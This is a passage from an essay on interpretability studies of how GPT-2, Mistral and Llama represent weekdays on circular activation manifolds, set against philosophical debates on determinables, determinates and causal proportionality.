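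Engels and colleagues chose this definition to identify representations that need several dimensions to describe an object, and a one-hot code for breeds describes each dog with one. But the test is one-sided when used to decide whether a network has one variable or seven properties. A low mixture index shows that the values share dimensions, but a high one doesn't rule out a single variable, because the values of one variable can each have their own dimension.

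### Irreducible in two senses

Philosophers use "irreducible" in another sense when they dispute whether a determinable is anything beyond its determinates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong, who did much to make this a question about properties rather than words, first held that determinables reduce to their determinates, then that they don't, and later returned to his first view.

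Neither kind of irreducibility implies the other. A philosopher who thinks being a day of the week is nothing more than being Monday, or Tuesday, or one of the others can accept that GPT-2 arranges the seven days on an irreducible circle. Someone who thinks breed is a property in its own right can also accept that a network gives each breed a separate direction.

The statistical kind also depends on how often each value occurs. If 90% of the day names in a text were "Monday", a line through Monday's point would include at least 90% of the inputs, and a perfect circle would score as a mixture. But whether day of the week is a property over and above the seven days can hardly depend on how often each day is mentioned.

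### How the circle came to light

The search relied on a prediction about how sparse autoencoders (SAEs) represent a circle. If an SAE had only two latents to rebuild a circle, both would have to be active on nearly every input. Training penalises active latents, so an SAE with more latents available should instead learn many, each covering a stretch of the circle. Latents for neighbouring stretches would point in similar directions, so grouping latents by direction could reveal the circle.

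To check this on artificial data, Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with ten latents on points from a single circle. The latents spread out around the circle, with no natural choice of directions, so the split into separate latents came from the SAE.

In GPT-2 they sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster they rebuilt the activations from its latents alone, then plotted them along their principal components, the directions in which they varied most. They inspected about 500 clusters by eye and found the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, a similar search of 65,536 latents from layer 8 gave about 2,700 clusters. They inspected about 2,000 of these and found the days and months again, but no other obviously interpretable and irreducible features. In Mistral's circle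 of days, the word "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday.

The plots are good evidence that the activations are arranged in calendar order. Principal components are computed from the activations alone, without the day labels, so the method does not favour the order of the week. If the seven days were perpendicular vectors of equal length, they would vary equally in six directions, and there would be no reason to expect their principal components to show calendar order.

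The two scores are a less reliable guide. When Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the scores put the months 105th. Clusters for the word "such" and the letter "B" also ranked near the top, although neither is an obvious determinable.

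The search groups latents that point in similar directions, so it would miss any determinable whose values have perpendicular directions. The small number of circles it found is therefore weak evidence about how many determinables these networks represent. Engels and colleagues were unsure why they found so few. They suggest that some features may have more than two dimensions, that the clustering may be too weak, or that there may not be many to find.

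In the GPT-2 plots, the weekday circle usually appears in the second and third principal components. The first component represents intensity, and the circle's radius grows with it, so Engels and colleagues describe the whole shape as a cone. All seven days extend along the cone's axis, as they would if they had the shared component for being a day that the combined reading proposes. But the plots leave out inputs on which no latent in the cluster is active, so they don't establish that the axis separates days from other words. The cone also differs from the simplest version of the combined reading, in which the shared component and the deviation have fixed lengths.

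### Moving the day on the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering all seven days and intervals of one to seven days, and a similar set for the months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday prompts and 143 of the 144 month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give (7 and 12). A network can therefore arrange the days in a circle without being able to calculate with them.

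Engels and colleagues list the individual mistakes, which allow a rough check on the prediction that noise on a circle causes confusion between neighbouring days. Neither Mistral's nor Llama's mistakes fit that prediction. Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekday answers, 13 were exactly one day too early and none was one day too late. Noise should push answers both ways, so this looks more like miscounting. Of Llama's 20 wrong answers, 18 were Tuesday or Thursday, which suggests a preference for certain answers.

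The intervention itself had three steps:

1. They reduced the activations at the day's token to their first five principal components, and fitted a linear map from these to a plane in which day k should land at (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7).
2. They replaced the activation's position in that plane with the position of a different day.
3. They set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts, since other parts of the activation might also carry the original day and interfere.

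They did this for each of the 49 weekday prompts with each of the six other days, which made 294 trials, and ran 1,584 trials for the months. To measure the effect, they compared the model's scores (logits) for the originally correct answer and the answer that would be correct for the substituted day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the original answer's score was on average 2.58 points lower than the new answer's, a gap that makes the new answer about 13 times as probable. In the early layers of both models, moving the day on the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation. The effect faded at layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

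The circle in the fitted plane could be an artifact of the fitting, because a linear map can send seven perpendicular day vectors to seven evenly spaced points on a circle. Using only five principal components makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the test at layer 8 with the plane that the SAE clusters had picked out. The average gap was somewhat smaller but still large, at 2.01 points. They then applied both planes, unchanged, to layer 6. The plane fitted at layer 8 had no useful effect (the original answer stayed 0.029 points ahead), but with the cluster plane the original answer still fell 2.32 points behind. The cluster plane, which they found without using the task's answers, thus seems to capture something more stable.

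These trials show that the position in the plane is enough to tell later layers which day the prompt mentions. They don't show that later layers use the distances between positions. Each trial put the activation at one of the seven day points, and a network with seven separate detectors, each responding to one point, would give the same results. The experiment therefore supports a claim about the vehicle, that this plane carries the day, and leaves open whether the days are values of one variable. (Whether points between the days mean anything is a separate experiment.)

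Engels and colleagues also looked for the answer at the last token. They took Mistral's activations at layer 25 and subtracted everything that the starting day and the interval predict separately. The remainder showed a clear circle of answers in calendar order. This suggested that the model might use the "clock" method, which other researchers had found in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic (arithmetic that starts again after a fixed number, as the week does). Those networks represent each number as an angle and add the angles. If Mistral worked this way, it would use the arrangement of the days to calculate. But a circle of answers could also form after the calculation, as a way of storing the result.

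### Addition in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined the calculation directly in Llama 3.1 8B. The tests covered days, months and hours on a 24-hour clock, with intervals of up to two full cycles, as well as plain sums such as "6+8=". For intervals within one cycle, the model correctly answered 92% of the weekday questions, 82% of the month questions and 97% of the hour questions.

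The model's mistakes are evidence against rotation, because on a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. The model answered every month question correctly when the answer fell within the same calendar year, but only 55% when it fell later. For weekdays, with Monday as the first day, the figures were 95% and 65%. Part of the gap comes from long intervals, which always run past the end of the cycle, but most of the errors on short intervals also came from questions that ran past the end.

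Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to locate the calculation. This method learns a small subspace of the activations such that swapping its contents between two prompts changes the answer as changing one variable should. In the weekday task, they found one subspace for the starting day and another for the interval at the last token, just before the block of neurons in layer 18. Swapping them had the predicted effect in 98.7% and 98.5% of tests, respectively. Immediately after that block, the two inputs were no longer cleanly separable, but a subspace for the answer had appeared, and swapping it worked in 98.3% of tests. The block of neurons evidently combines the two inputs. If it did so by rotating a weekday circle, there should be one at the last token in layer 18. Using a probe, the researchers could find the circle at the day's own token throughout, but at the last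 token it reliably appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the inputs had been combined.

Feucht and colleagues tested what layer 18 computes by transplanting the relevant part of its activation between tasks. When they moved it from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to output 14, because August is the eighth month. It sometimes output 114, perhaps because the month task never needs a hundreds place. These two kinds of answer made up more than 60% of cases, and the model never output a month. In the reverse transplant, an activation from "6+8=" made the model output "February". Questions whose answer is March could produce either 3 or 15 in the addition prompt, depending on the interval, so the activation at this layer carries a sum that is more specific than the month. Even when the model had given the wrong month, the transplant often produced the correct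 sum.

The model stores the sum on several circles, none of which has a period of seven. A number n can be placed on a circle of period T at an angle of 360n/T degrees. Numbers with the same last digit therefore share a point on a circle of period 10, and all even numbers share a point on a circle of period 2. Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit base 10, and the weekday task relied mainly on the first three. Changing the angles on these circles shifted the model's answers to the cyclic questions, although the researchers had found the circles using only plain addition. The changes required a radius ten times its normal size, and they failed on some prompts.

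In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, perform most of this computation. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent when Feucht and colleagues kept only these neurons active in that layer's block, set them to zero, or reversed their signs. The cyclic tasks use intervals within one cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 neurons | The 28 set to zero | Signs reversed | Guessing |
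|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 | 4.2 |
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The evidence is least consistent for weekdays. People agree that August is the eighth month, but not on whether the week starts on Sunday or Monday, and the model has no consistent numbering either. The transplant results made sense only if Monday was 5, but the best fit for changing the angles made Saturday 0 and Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They base their claim about weekdays on the neurons. Without those neurons, accuracy falls from 92% to 41%, which is still well above guessing, so something else must contribute. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so Mistral may use a different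 method.

### What the network uses the circle for

The two studies fit together if the circle identifies the starting day and the addition neurons then work with a number. A linear operation on the plane of the circle can't convert the day to that number. If Monday is 1, the odd days are Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday, and no straight line separates those four points from the other three, but the network's circle of period 2 depends on that distinction. The network must either use directions outside the plane or convert the day with a non-linear step, such as a block of neurons. A non-linear conversion at the day's token seems more likely, because Engels and colleagues removed the day from every direction outside the plane at an early layer and the substituted day still took effect. This is an inference across two slightly different Llama models, and neither study traced the conversion.

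On this account, the circle's arrangement may matter little to the calculation. The conversion could work like a table with seven entries, one for each day, which would make the model's inconsistent numbering less surprising. This is close to the seven-property reading. But the addition that follows uses the same neurons for all the days, and also for months, hours and plain numbers. The one-variable reading predicts an operation shared across values in this way, though here the variable is a number, represented by a set of base-10 circles. The network therefore seems to treat the days as values of an ordered variable for this task without using the weekday circle to do it.

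Engels and colleagues considered another definition of features, which more directly addresses whether the model uses them. Under this definition, a subspace is a representation space for a task if replacing that part of the activation on any prompt with its value from another prompt always makes the model give the other prompt's answer. The space is reducible if it splits into two perpendicular representation spaces whose separate effects add up to their joint effect. They preferred the statistical definition because the task-based one requires a fixed set of prompts, which rules out an open-ended search. But a definition based on use perhaps has to depend on the task, since the circle might play no part in adding days and still matter for judging which days are close together.

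### Whether the day or the determinable is the cause

Substituting Thursday for Monday changes the activation's exact coordinates, its angle on the circle and the day it represents. The model's answer changes too, but it is less obvious which of these properties is causally responsible. One could argue that only the exact coordinates are, since they are the most specific property and already guarantee the answer.

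The philosopher Yablo rejects this reasoning for determinables and determinates in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at red things, and it pecks at a scarlet patch. The patch's scarlet color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would be absurd to conclude that its redness was irrelevant. Being scarlet is a specific way of being red, so the two properties don't compete as causes of the peck. Yablo makes the same point about a pigeon trained only on crimson patches, whose pecking also depends on the patch's redness.

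A determinable and its determinate may still differ in how well they match the effect. Yablo says that x screens off y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. A cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it screens off anything more specific and nothing less specific screens it off. For the pigeon trained on red, redness screens off scarlet, since a crimson patch would have had the same effect. For the pigeon trained on crimson, redness without crimson would not have produced the effect, so crimson is the better candidate for the cause.

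On the weekday circle, the exact activation is almost never the proportional cause of the model's answer. Engels and colleagues varied both the radius and the angle in Mistral and concluded that the model reads the day from the angle. Within limits, an activation at the same angle but a different radius would have produced the same answer, so the angle screens off the exact coordinates.

Either the specific day or the determinable can also be proportional to the effect, depending on which effect one measures. If the effect is that the model answers "Wednesday" rather than "Saturday", then being Monday matters and being a day is not enough. But being a day may be enough if the effect is only that the model answers with some day, because Thursday would have done as well as Monday. Engels and colleagues measured the gap between the scores for two days, and they substituted only days for days.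 Their method also kept the average activation over prompts that all contained a day, so any shared component for being a day was present in every trial. They therefore tested the determinates while holding the determinable fixed.

The sums in Llama 3.1 raise the same issue one level down. A sum of 14 leads to "February", but so would a sum of 2. The remainder after division by 12, rather than the sum, is therefore proportional to the answer, insofar as the model gets the division right. Its accuracy falls as the sums grow, so the specific sum does make a difference to whether it answers correctly.

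Critics of Yablo's account mainly target his further proposal that mental states relate to brain states as determinables do to determinates. *Determination and mental causation (1997)* argues that this proposal fails on two common accounts of the mental, and *Crimson brain, red mind (2008)* objects that it violates conditions on determination, including the incompatibility of determinates. A similar caution applies to networks. Position on the circle and day of the week can both have more and less specific values, but a position is not a specific way of being a day. Yablo's point therefore applies among vehicles, such as positions, or among contents, such as days, but it can't by itself connect the two.

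*Mental Causation and the Determination Relation* argues that Yablo's observations have less force than he thought, but that they point towards a contrastive account of causation, in which one thing rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. This account suits interventions well, because each trial already compares two inputs and two outputs. Engels and colleagues contrasted one day with another, and Feucht and colleagues contrasted one sum with another. Testing for the determinable would require contrasting a day with no day at all. An experimenter would remove the shared component, leave the position on the circle in place, and see whether the model still answers with a day.

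## Activations between the seven days

In their substitution trials, Engels and colleagues moved activations only from one day's position to another's. They also placed Mistral's activations at a grid of angles and radii, including points between the days, but recorded only which day scored highest at each point. Their results therefore don't show what, if anything, the arcs between neighbouring days represent. If the ring represents continuous time, a point halfway from Monday to Tuesday should stand for midnight. If the network has only seven states, the arc may be only a line that researchers have drawn between two of them. In 2026 two groups steered Llama 3.1 8B along these arcs. One reported in May that the model's output changes smoothly along the way. The other reported in October that it changes in steps, and argued that the arcs have no content.

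### Smooth changes near the output

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They took its activations at layer 28 of 32, reduced them to 64 dimensions, and averaged the activations for questions with the same correct answer, which gave seven points, one for each day. They then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the seven points in calendar order and back to the start.

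They fitted a similar curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The distance between two such lists p and q is

d(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)).

The circle in the outputs depends on the small probabilities the model gives to days other than its answer. If the model always put all its probability on one day, any two days would be at the maximum distance of 1, and there would be no circle. Suppose instead that it gives 90% to its answer and 5% to each neighbouring day. The distance from Monday is then 0.76 for Tuesday, 0.97 for Wednesday and 1 for Thursday. The actual outputs follow this kind of pattern. Goodfire, an interpretability company that published its own account of the work, describes them as seven clusters in a rough circle, and notes that when the model answers Monday, it gives Sunday and Tuesday more probability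 than Thursday.

This somewhat supports the prediction that errors should fall on neighbouring days, although the wrong answers of Mistral and Llama 3 didn't support it. But this evidence is about the answer, and a model that adds numbers and sometimes miscounts by one would also spread its probability over neighbouring days.

Distances along the two curves correlate at 0.99, but this is limited evidence because Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order of the days when they fitted the curves. Even if the seven activations were perpendicular vectors of equal length, a closed spline through them in calendar order would have seven equal arcs, and distance along it would be proportional to the number of days. Straight-line distances between the activations are a better test, since such vectors would all be equally far apart. These distances correlate with distances along the output curve at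 0.89.

The steering experiment compared the fitted curve with a straight line as paths from one day to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday. For each path, the researchers replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved steadily from Tuesday to Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, whereas along the line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The straight path also took the outputs much further from those the model produces without intervention (a cumulative distance of 0.93, against 0.34 along the curve). When the researchers searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve, the path they found was closer to the fitted curve than to a straight line.

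These results are good evidence that a path from Tuesday to Friday should pass near Wednesday and Thursday, but weaker evidence about the path between two neighbouring days. On the ideal circle of radius one, the straight line from Tuesday to Friday comes within 0.22 of the centre, while the line from Monday to Tuesday stays at least 0.90 away and so hardly differs from the arc. The comparison between the two methods is therefore mostly about longer distances.

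Seven separate detectors would also produce a smooth change between neighbouring days. Suppose each day's score is ten times the dot product between the activation and that day's vector on the ideal circle, and the model converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. As the activation moves from Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday's share of the two days' combined probability is 2% at the start, 13% a quarter of the way, 50% halfway, 87% three quarters of the way and 98% at the end. Nothing in this calculation represents a time between the days. The researchers measured only the probabilities of the seven day names and the total for all other outputs, so an activation that did represent midnight could at most have split the probability between Monday and Tuesday. Uncertainty about which day it was would produce the same split.

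Intermediate values are meaningful in another experiment from the same paper. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video in which a car tries to get out of a valley. They fitted a curve to the network's activations for different positions of the car and steered along it. The decoded frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill, whereas steering along a straight path produced a blurred or ambiguously placed car. Position is continuous and an image can show any position, but days are discrete and the model has no name for anything between Monday and Tuesday.

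Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks whose answers are themselves values of the concept, and that all their experiments manipulate the output directly rather than a quantity the model uses to compute it.

### Steps when the steering comes early

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examine what they call the continuous manifold assumption, which holds that points throughout a fitted curve or surface correspond to meaningful values of the concept. They would accept the assumption only if intermediate activations occur on natural inputs and affect the model's later behaviour as intermediate values would.

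They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. Their main prompts were 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each repeated for all seven days. They avoided date questions in these prompts because a date question almost forces the model to answer with a day, which might itself make the results look discrete. The names of the seven days received 74% of the probability when the model had to answer a date question, compared with 2% at the end of the plain sentences.

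To construct the ring, Gupta and colleagues followed the method of the May paper and fitted a closed cubic spline σ through the seven day averages. They steered by replacing the activation a at the day's token with

x = a + σ(u) − c,

where c is the average for the day in the sentence and u is the chosen position on the ring. The sentence's other peculiarities thus stay in place while the day component moves.

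Steering along the ring in equal steps at layer 2 changed the output little near each day and rapidly between days. The activations in later layers followed the same pattern, and the contrast between the days and the arcs between them grew from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, produced a smoother change.

They repeated the comparison on the date questions from the May paper and found steps at the day's token in layer 2, but a smooth change at the answer's position in layer 28. The two papers concern different activations, so they don't conflict about what the model does. At the day's token, the day in the question can be read off perfectly from layer 2 onwards. At the answer's position, the answer can't be read off with more than 80% accuracy until layer 18, the layer where Feucht and colleagues located the addition. So one ring runs through the days mentioned in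 the questions, and the other runs through the answers. Smooth steering on the ring of answers is mainly evidence about how the model converts a nearly finished answer into probabilities.

If the later layers round each position on the early ring to the nearest day, the differences between positions near Monday have no content for the rest of the network. This holds even if the ring at layer 2 is continuous, because only the later layers use the activation.

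### The sensitivity map

The steps suggested a more general test, based on earlier work on activation plateaus. According to Gupta and colleagues, studies by Janiak and colleagues (2024) and others found that activations from ordinary inputs often lie in stable regions, where a small change has little effect on later layers. The effect is much greater at the boundaries between these regions. The arcs should therefore be about as stable as the day points if they are part of what the network represents, and more sensitive if they are merely gaps between states.

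Gupta and colleagues measured sensitivity with the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each entry of the layer-28 activation changes with each entry of the layer-2 activation. They combined sensitivity in all directions into one number using the matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They computed this norm at 56 positions around the ring and 17 distances from its centre, up to 1.6 times the ring's radius. The map for Llama had seven minima, one at each day. Each minimum extended outwards beyond the ring, which explains the paper's term "spokes".

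The table gives the ratio of the sensitivity between days to the sensitivity at the days, measured on the ring. A value of 1 means the two sensitivities are equal. The readings for Mistral and GPT-2 XL come from the same plain sentences as Llama's.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
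| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the ring's span | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The large values in the second row reflect the same steps. A move from Monday to Tuesday must change the day at some point, and in Llama and Mistral most of the change happens between the two days. The other rows are more relevant to whether the arcs lie outside the network's usual states, because a change in a random direction doesn't turn one day into another. In those rows, the differences are only 9% in Llama and 25% in Mistral, and there is none in GPT-2 XL. The steps are therefore well supported in Llama and Mistral, but the evidence that the arcs lie outside the usual states is weaker in those models and absent in GPT-2 XL.

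The pattern might also come from the output vocabulary, which contains only seven day names. To check this, Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 tokens for the days (each name with and without a leading space) from the output. The overall effect became smaller, but the seven peaks remained. They also found that the tokens whose scores followed the most regular seven-peak pattern around the ring weren't day names. The output vectors of these tokens were no more similar to those of the day names than random tokens' vectors are. Day names therefore contribute to the pattern but don't fully explain it.

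Another difficulty is that the fitting procedure determines the spline's path, and a different path between Monday and Tuesday might be less sensitive. The map covers points nearer to and farther from the centre, but not paths that leave the surface swept out by the spokes. Gupta and colleagues reply that they deliberately used the same construction as the May paper, and that a fitted curve running through unstable regions is a problem for anyone who uses it for interpretation or steering.

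They also concede that nobody yet knows what causes activation plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the activations that ordinary inputs produce. Even if it does, the map has a simple explanation. The token at layer 2 is always one of seven words, so the network could learn stable responses at those seven places but had no opportunity to learn them in between. This would be true whether the words name values of one variable or seven unrelated things, so the map alone can't distinguish those cases. But anyone who thinks the variable is continuous still has to explain why responses are less stable between the days.

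### Time of day

Engels and colleagues suggested that the ring might represent time continuously, since phrases for early and late times shifted a day's activation towards the previous or following day. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock times and all seven days. The time comes before the day because an activation in Llama can reflect only the words up to its own token.

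The activations varied most along a direction that tracked almost only the clock time. The ring of days lay in the plane of the next two principal components, at 88 degrees to the clock direction. That plane contained 0.2% of the variation between the average activations for different hours.

The remaining 0.2% did have the pattern that Engels and colleagues reported. Early times moved the activation slightly towards the previous day and late times towards the next. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If a full day corresponded to one step around an even ring, with noon at the day's own point, each hour would shift the activation by about 2.1 degrees and 11 p.m. would lie almost 24 degrees past noon. The largest observed shift would correspond to about three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar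 size, so it is doubtful that the shifts represent time.

A steering experiment provides stronger evidence. Gupta and colleagues used prompts that end just before a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and calculated the model's average predicted hour from 625 ways of writing a clock time. They then moved the activation at the day's token up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. On the continuous reading, halfway corresponds to 12 hours, but the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A move of the same size along a direction off the ring that separates late from early times changed the prediction by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 the other. The method can therefore detect an effect on the predicted hour, and the model represents the time of day but doesn't use the arcs to do so.

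In Llama, the activation for a morning on Tuesday combines a position for Tuesday with a largely independent component for the hour. In this code, Tuesday morning therefore adds a dimension to Tuesday, as rain does to a rainy Saturday, and isn't a determinate of it. Tuesday seems to be as specific as the representation of the day gets, at least in this plane.

### Uncertainty between two days

The arcs might also represent doubt about which day it is. If so, the activation for a sentence that slightly favours Monday over Tuesday should lie between those for the two days, but closer to Monday's. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The prompts covered all 21 pairs of days in both orders, at five levels, from "always" one day and "never" the other to the reverse. The researchers read the activation at the final full stop,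 in layer 28 of Llama.

The activations stayed near the spoke of one of the two days named in the prompt instead of filling the arcs, and they moved inwards as the wording became more balanced. At an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller than when the wording fully favoured one day. For days two apart, this distance fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angular distance to the nearest spoke stayed at about a fifth of a day. Once the wording favoured the other day, 76 to 95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke.

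Averaging the activations across all prompts would have hidden the difference between the two groups. If half the prompts produce activations on Monday's spoke and the other half on Wednesday's, the average lies on Tuesday's spoke, even though no prompt mentions Tuesday and no single activation lies there. Gupta and colleagues therefore analysed the two groups separately.

The same calculation is also evidence against another interpretation of the arcs, that the network has seven properties that come in degrees. An equal linear mix of the Monday and Wednesday activations would lie in Tuesday's direction, at 0.62 of the ring's radius. The observed activations moved inwards but didn't turn towards Tuesday. Within the plane, the network seems to represent one candidate day more weakly rather than both at once. This fits exclusion, although the network may still represent the other day outside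 the plane or at another token.

The main prompts may not express uncertainty. "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" describes several flights, each of which leaves on one definite day, and a person could be certain of the whole schedule. But the result doesn't depend on this wording. Gupta and colleagues tried five other kinds of phrase, including "Perhaps X, perhaps Y" and percentages, and again found two groups on the spokes that moved inwards as the wording became more even. Neighbouring days were the exception, because their spokes are too close together for the groups to separate cleanly. The disputed arcs are the ones between neighbouring days, so the evidence here comes mainly from days two or three apart.

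Another weakness is that the test read the activations at the full stop. In ordinary web text, the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size at tokens after the day's name, and the day becomes hard to identify from the activations. The full stop in these prompts evidently retained more than that, but the test may still have examined a weakened form of the representation.

### Weekdays in ordinary text

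The arcs could represent other things besides time and uncertainty. To look for them, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. They used a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and the rest to see where Llama's activations fall in it.

The activations formed seven distinct clusters, one for each day, once shifts shared by all seven days were subtracted. Before that, the arcs between days looked full, because activations for the same day had a root-mean-square scatter of 0.65 ring radii and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. But the preceding text might have shifted all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues therefore made seven versions of each excerpt, which differed only in the final word, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. The scatter fell to 0.23 ring radii. Since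 the halfway point to a neighbouring day is about 0.45 ring radii away, most activations then lay well inside their own day's part of the ring.

Subtraction removes only what the seven versions share. If a context had rotated every day slightly around the ring, subtraction would not have removed the rotation, because it moves Monday and Thursday in different directions. The researchers found that contexts mostly shift the ring and change its size, while its orientation stays much the same.

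The procedure splits the seven activations in each context into a mean m and deviations uᵢ, as in the definition of the combined reading. Any seven vectors can be split this way, but the deviations need not be as similar across contexts as they are here. This similarity doesn't show that the mean represents being a day. Each context's mean also includes whatever the preceding words contribute, and the experiment didn't compare it with the activation for a word that isn't a day, apart from plotting some other capitalised words as a control.

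English usually puts the time after the day, as in "Tuesday evening", and the excerpts stop at the day's name. Any effect of the following word would appear at a later token, which this test didn't cover. The natural text therefore supports the claim that preceding context leaves the arcs mostly empty, but not the somewhat broader claim that nothing ever fills them.

### Johansson's demand for continuity

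These results seem to rule out the idea that the seven days are determinates of one determinable, if one accepts an account that Ingvar Johansson proposed in 2000. He holds that two determinates of the same determinable "can always be continuously connected", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. One can pass from red to blue through intermediate colours without leaving colour, but no series of colours leads to a shape. Johansson counts two determinables where there is such a gap and only one where there is none.

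Applying the criterion literally to Llama's ring would yield seven determinables. One can move continuously between activations within Monday's stable region, but the path from there to Tuesday crosses a stretch that represents nothing. The days would then be as separate as colour and shape, which is an extreme version of the seven-property reading.

But the days themselves fail the continuity criterion, whatever experiments on a network show. Time passes continuously from Monday to Tuesday, but every moment belongs to one day or the other, so there is no day between them. *The Protestant Theory of Determinable Universals* (Simon 2013) discusses a similar case with colours. A canvas may be one shade of red in the middle and another along the border. Its colour facts depend on the colours of its parts, so describing it doesn't require a third, intermediate shade. Similarly, a night shift that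 starts on Monday and ends on Tuesday doesn't take place on an intermediate day. So if continuity is essential to determinables, day of the week isn't one.

It seems better to separate continuity from comparability, which Johansson's criterion joins. He explains the gap between colour and shape partly by saying that no colour resembles a shape more closely than any other colour does. Colours have both continuity and comparability, but a discrete series can have comparability alone. Monday is nearer to Tuesday than to Thursday, even though nothing lies between Monday and Tuesday. Only a gap in comparability distinguishes colour from shape, and the days have no such gap among them. One could keep the spirit of the criterion by requiring a chain of neighbours instead of a continuous path. Monday is connected to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday, while no chain of days leads to a price.

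Funkhouser's and Denby's models already permit discrete series like this, as does Johnson's account of order. Whole numbers are an obvious example. Spin, a property of particles whose measured values come in steps, may be another, though a complicated one. Wolff (2015), in *Spin as a determinable*, argues that a single determination relation can't cover spin number, spin components and spin values, and that spin number and spin value need separate treatment.

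The activations have the weaker kind of connection. The days are discrete, with no points between them, but the distances among their average activations still reflect their order. Gupta and colleagues found that the shortest closed route through the seven averages visits the days in calendar order. For the neutral prompts in the time-of-day experiment, this was true at every layer from 2 to 28.

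### What the seven days share

Continuity is also supposed to help explain why determinates resemble one another. On Johansson's view, as Simon presents it, coloured things genuinely share only two kinds of properties, exact shades such as Red₂₇ and colour itself, while red in general is a human grouping. Simon objects that Red₂₇ is more similar to Red₂₈ than to Blue₃₂, although all three share colour equally, so a shared determinable can't explain the difference in similarity. Shared properties at intermediate levels might explain it, but there would have to be a great many of them.

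The same objection applies to a component m for being a day. If all seven activations contain m, it makes them all alike to the same extent, so it can't put Monday nearer to Tuesday than to Thursday. Explaining the order by shared properties would require properties that only some of the days share, perhaps one for each of the 35 runs of two to six neighbouring days. A linear probe can pick out each of these runs on the ring, so the network needs nothing extra to represent the properties, but they follow from the arrangement and don't explain it.

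In the natural-text experiment, the clusters still lay in calendar order after Gupta and colleagues had subtracted everything the seven versions of a text had in common. This suggests that the remaining deviations make the activations differ and also make some of them more alike than others. In *Determinables and Brute Similarities*, Massin (2013) defends a similar view about properties. Massin argues against Johansson that whatever makes determinates similar can't be distinct from what makes them different, because imperfect similarity and imperfect difference are two aspects of one relation. If similarity came from the determinable alone, a shade of red considered by itself would not resemble a shade of yellow, which Massin thinks is clearly wrong.

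An analogy between vectors and properties clarifies what to look for in that dispute, but can't settle it. A network's deviations could put the seven days in order even if the days shared no common component. That would count against the combined reading, but not against comparability.

Simon's most difficult problem for Johansson concerns things that vary continuously and have no smallest parts. A rainbow of this kind has colour, but no part of it is a single exact shade all over, so it seems to have a determinable without any lowest determinate. Weekdays avoid this problem because a value such as Tuesday can't be divided into more specific days of the week. Seven discrete states in the network therefore match the days of the week better than a continuous ring would.

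### Spokes and strengths

The spokes fit two descriptions of the network. In the first, the network has seven features, each with its own direction in the plane and a strength that falls when the text gives weaker support for that day. This is close to the linear sum of Elhage and colleagues, except that only one of the seven features is strong at a time. In the second, the angle represents which of seven values a single variable has, and the distance from the centre represents how strongly the text supports that value. Both descriptions predict stable regions along the spokes, sensitive regions between them, and activations that move inwards when a sentence names two possible days.

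The readings don't predict the calendar order of the spokes equally well, and the seven-property reading still has to explain it. The argument from this order is no stronger after these experiments, because none of them tested whether a later layer uses the order.

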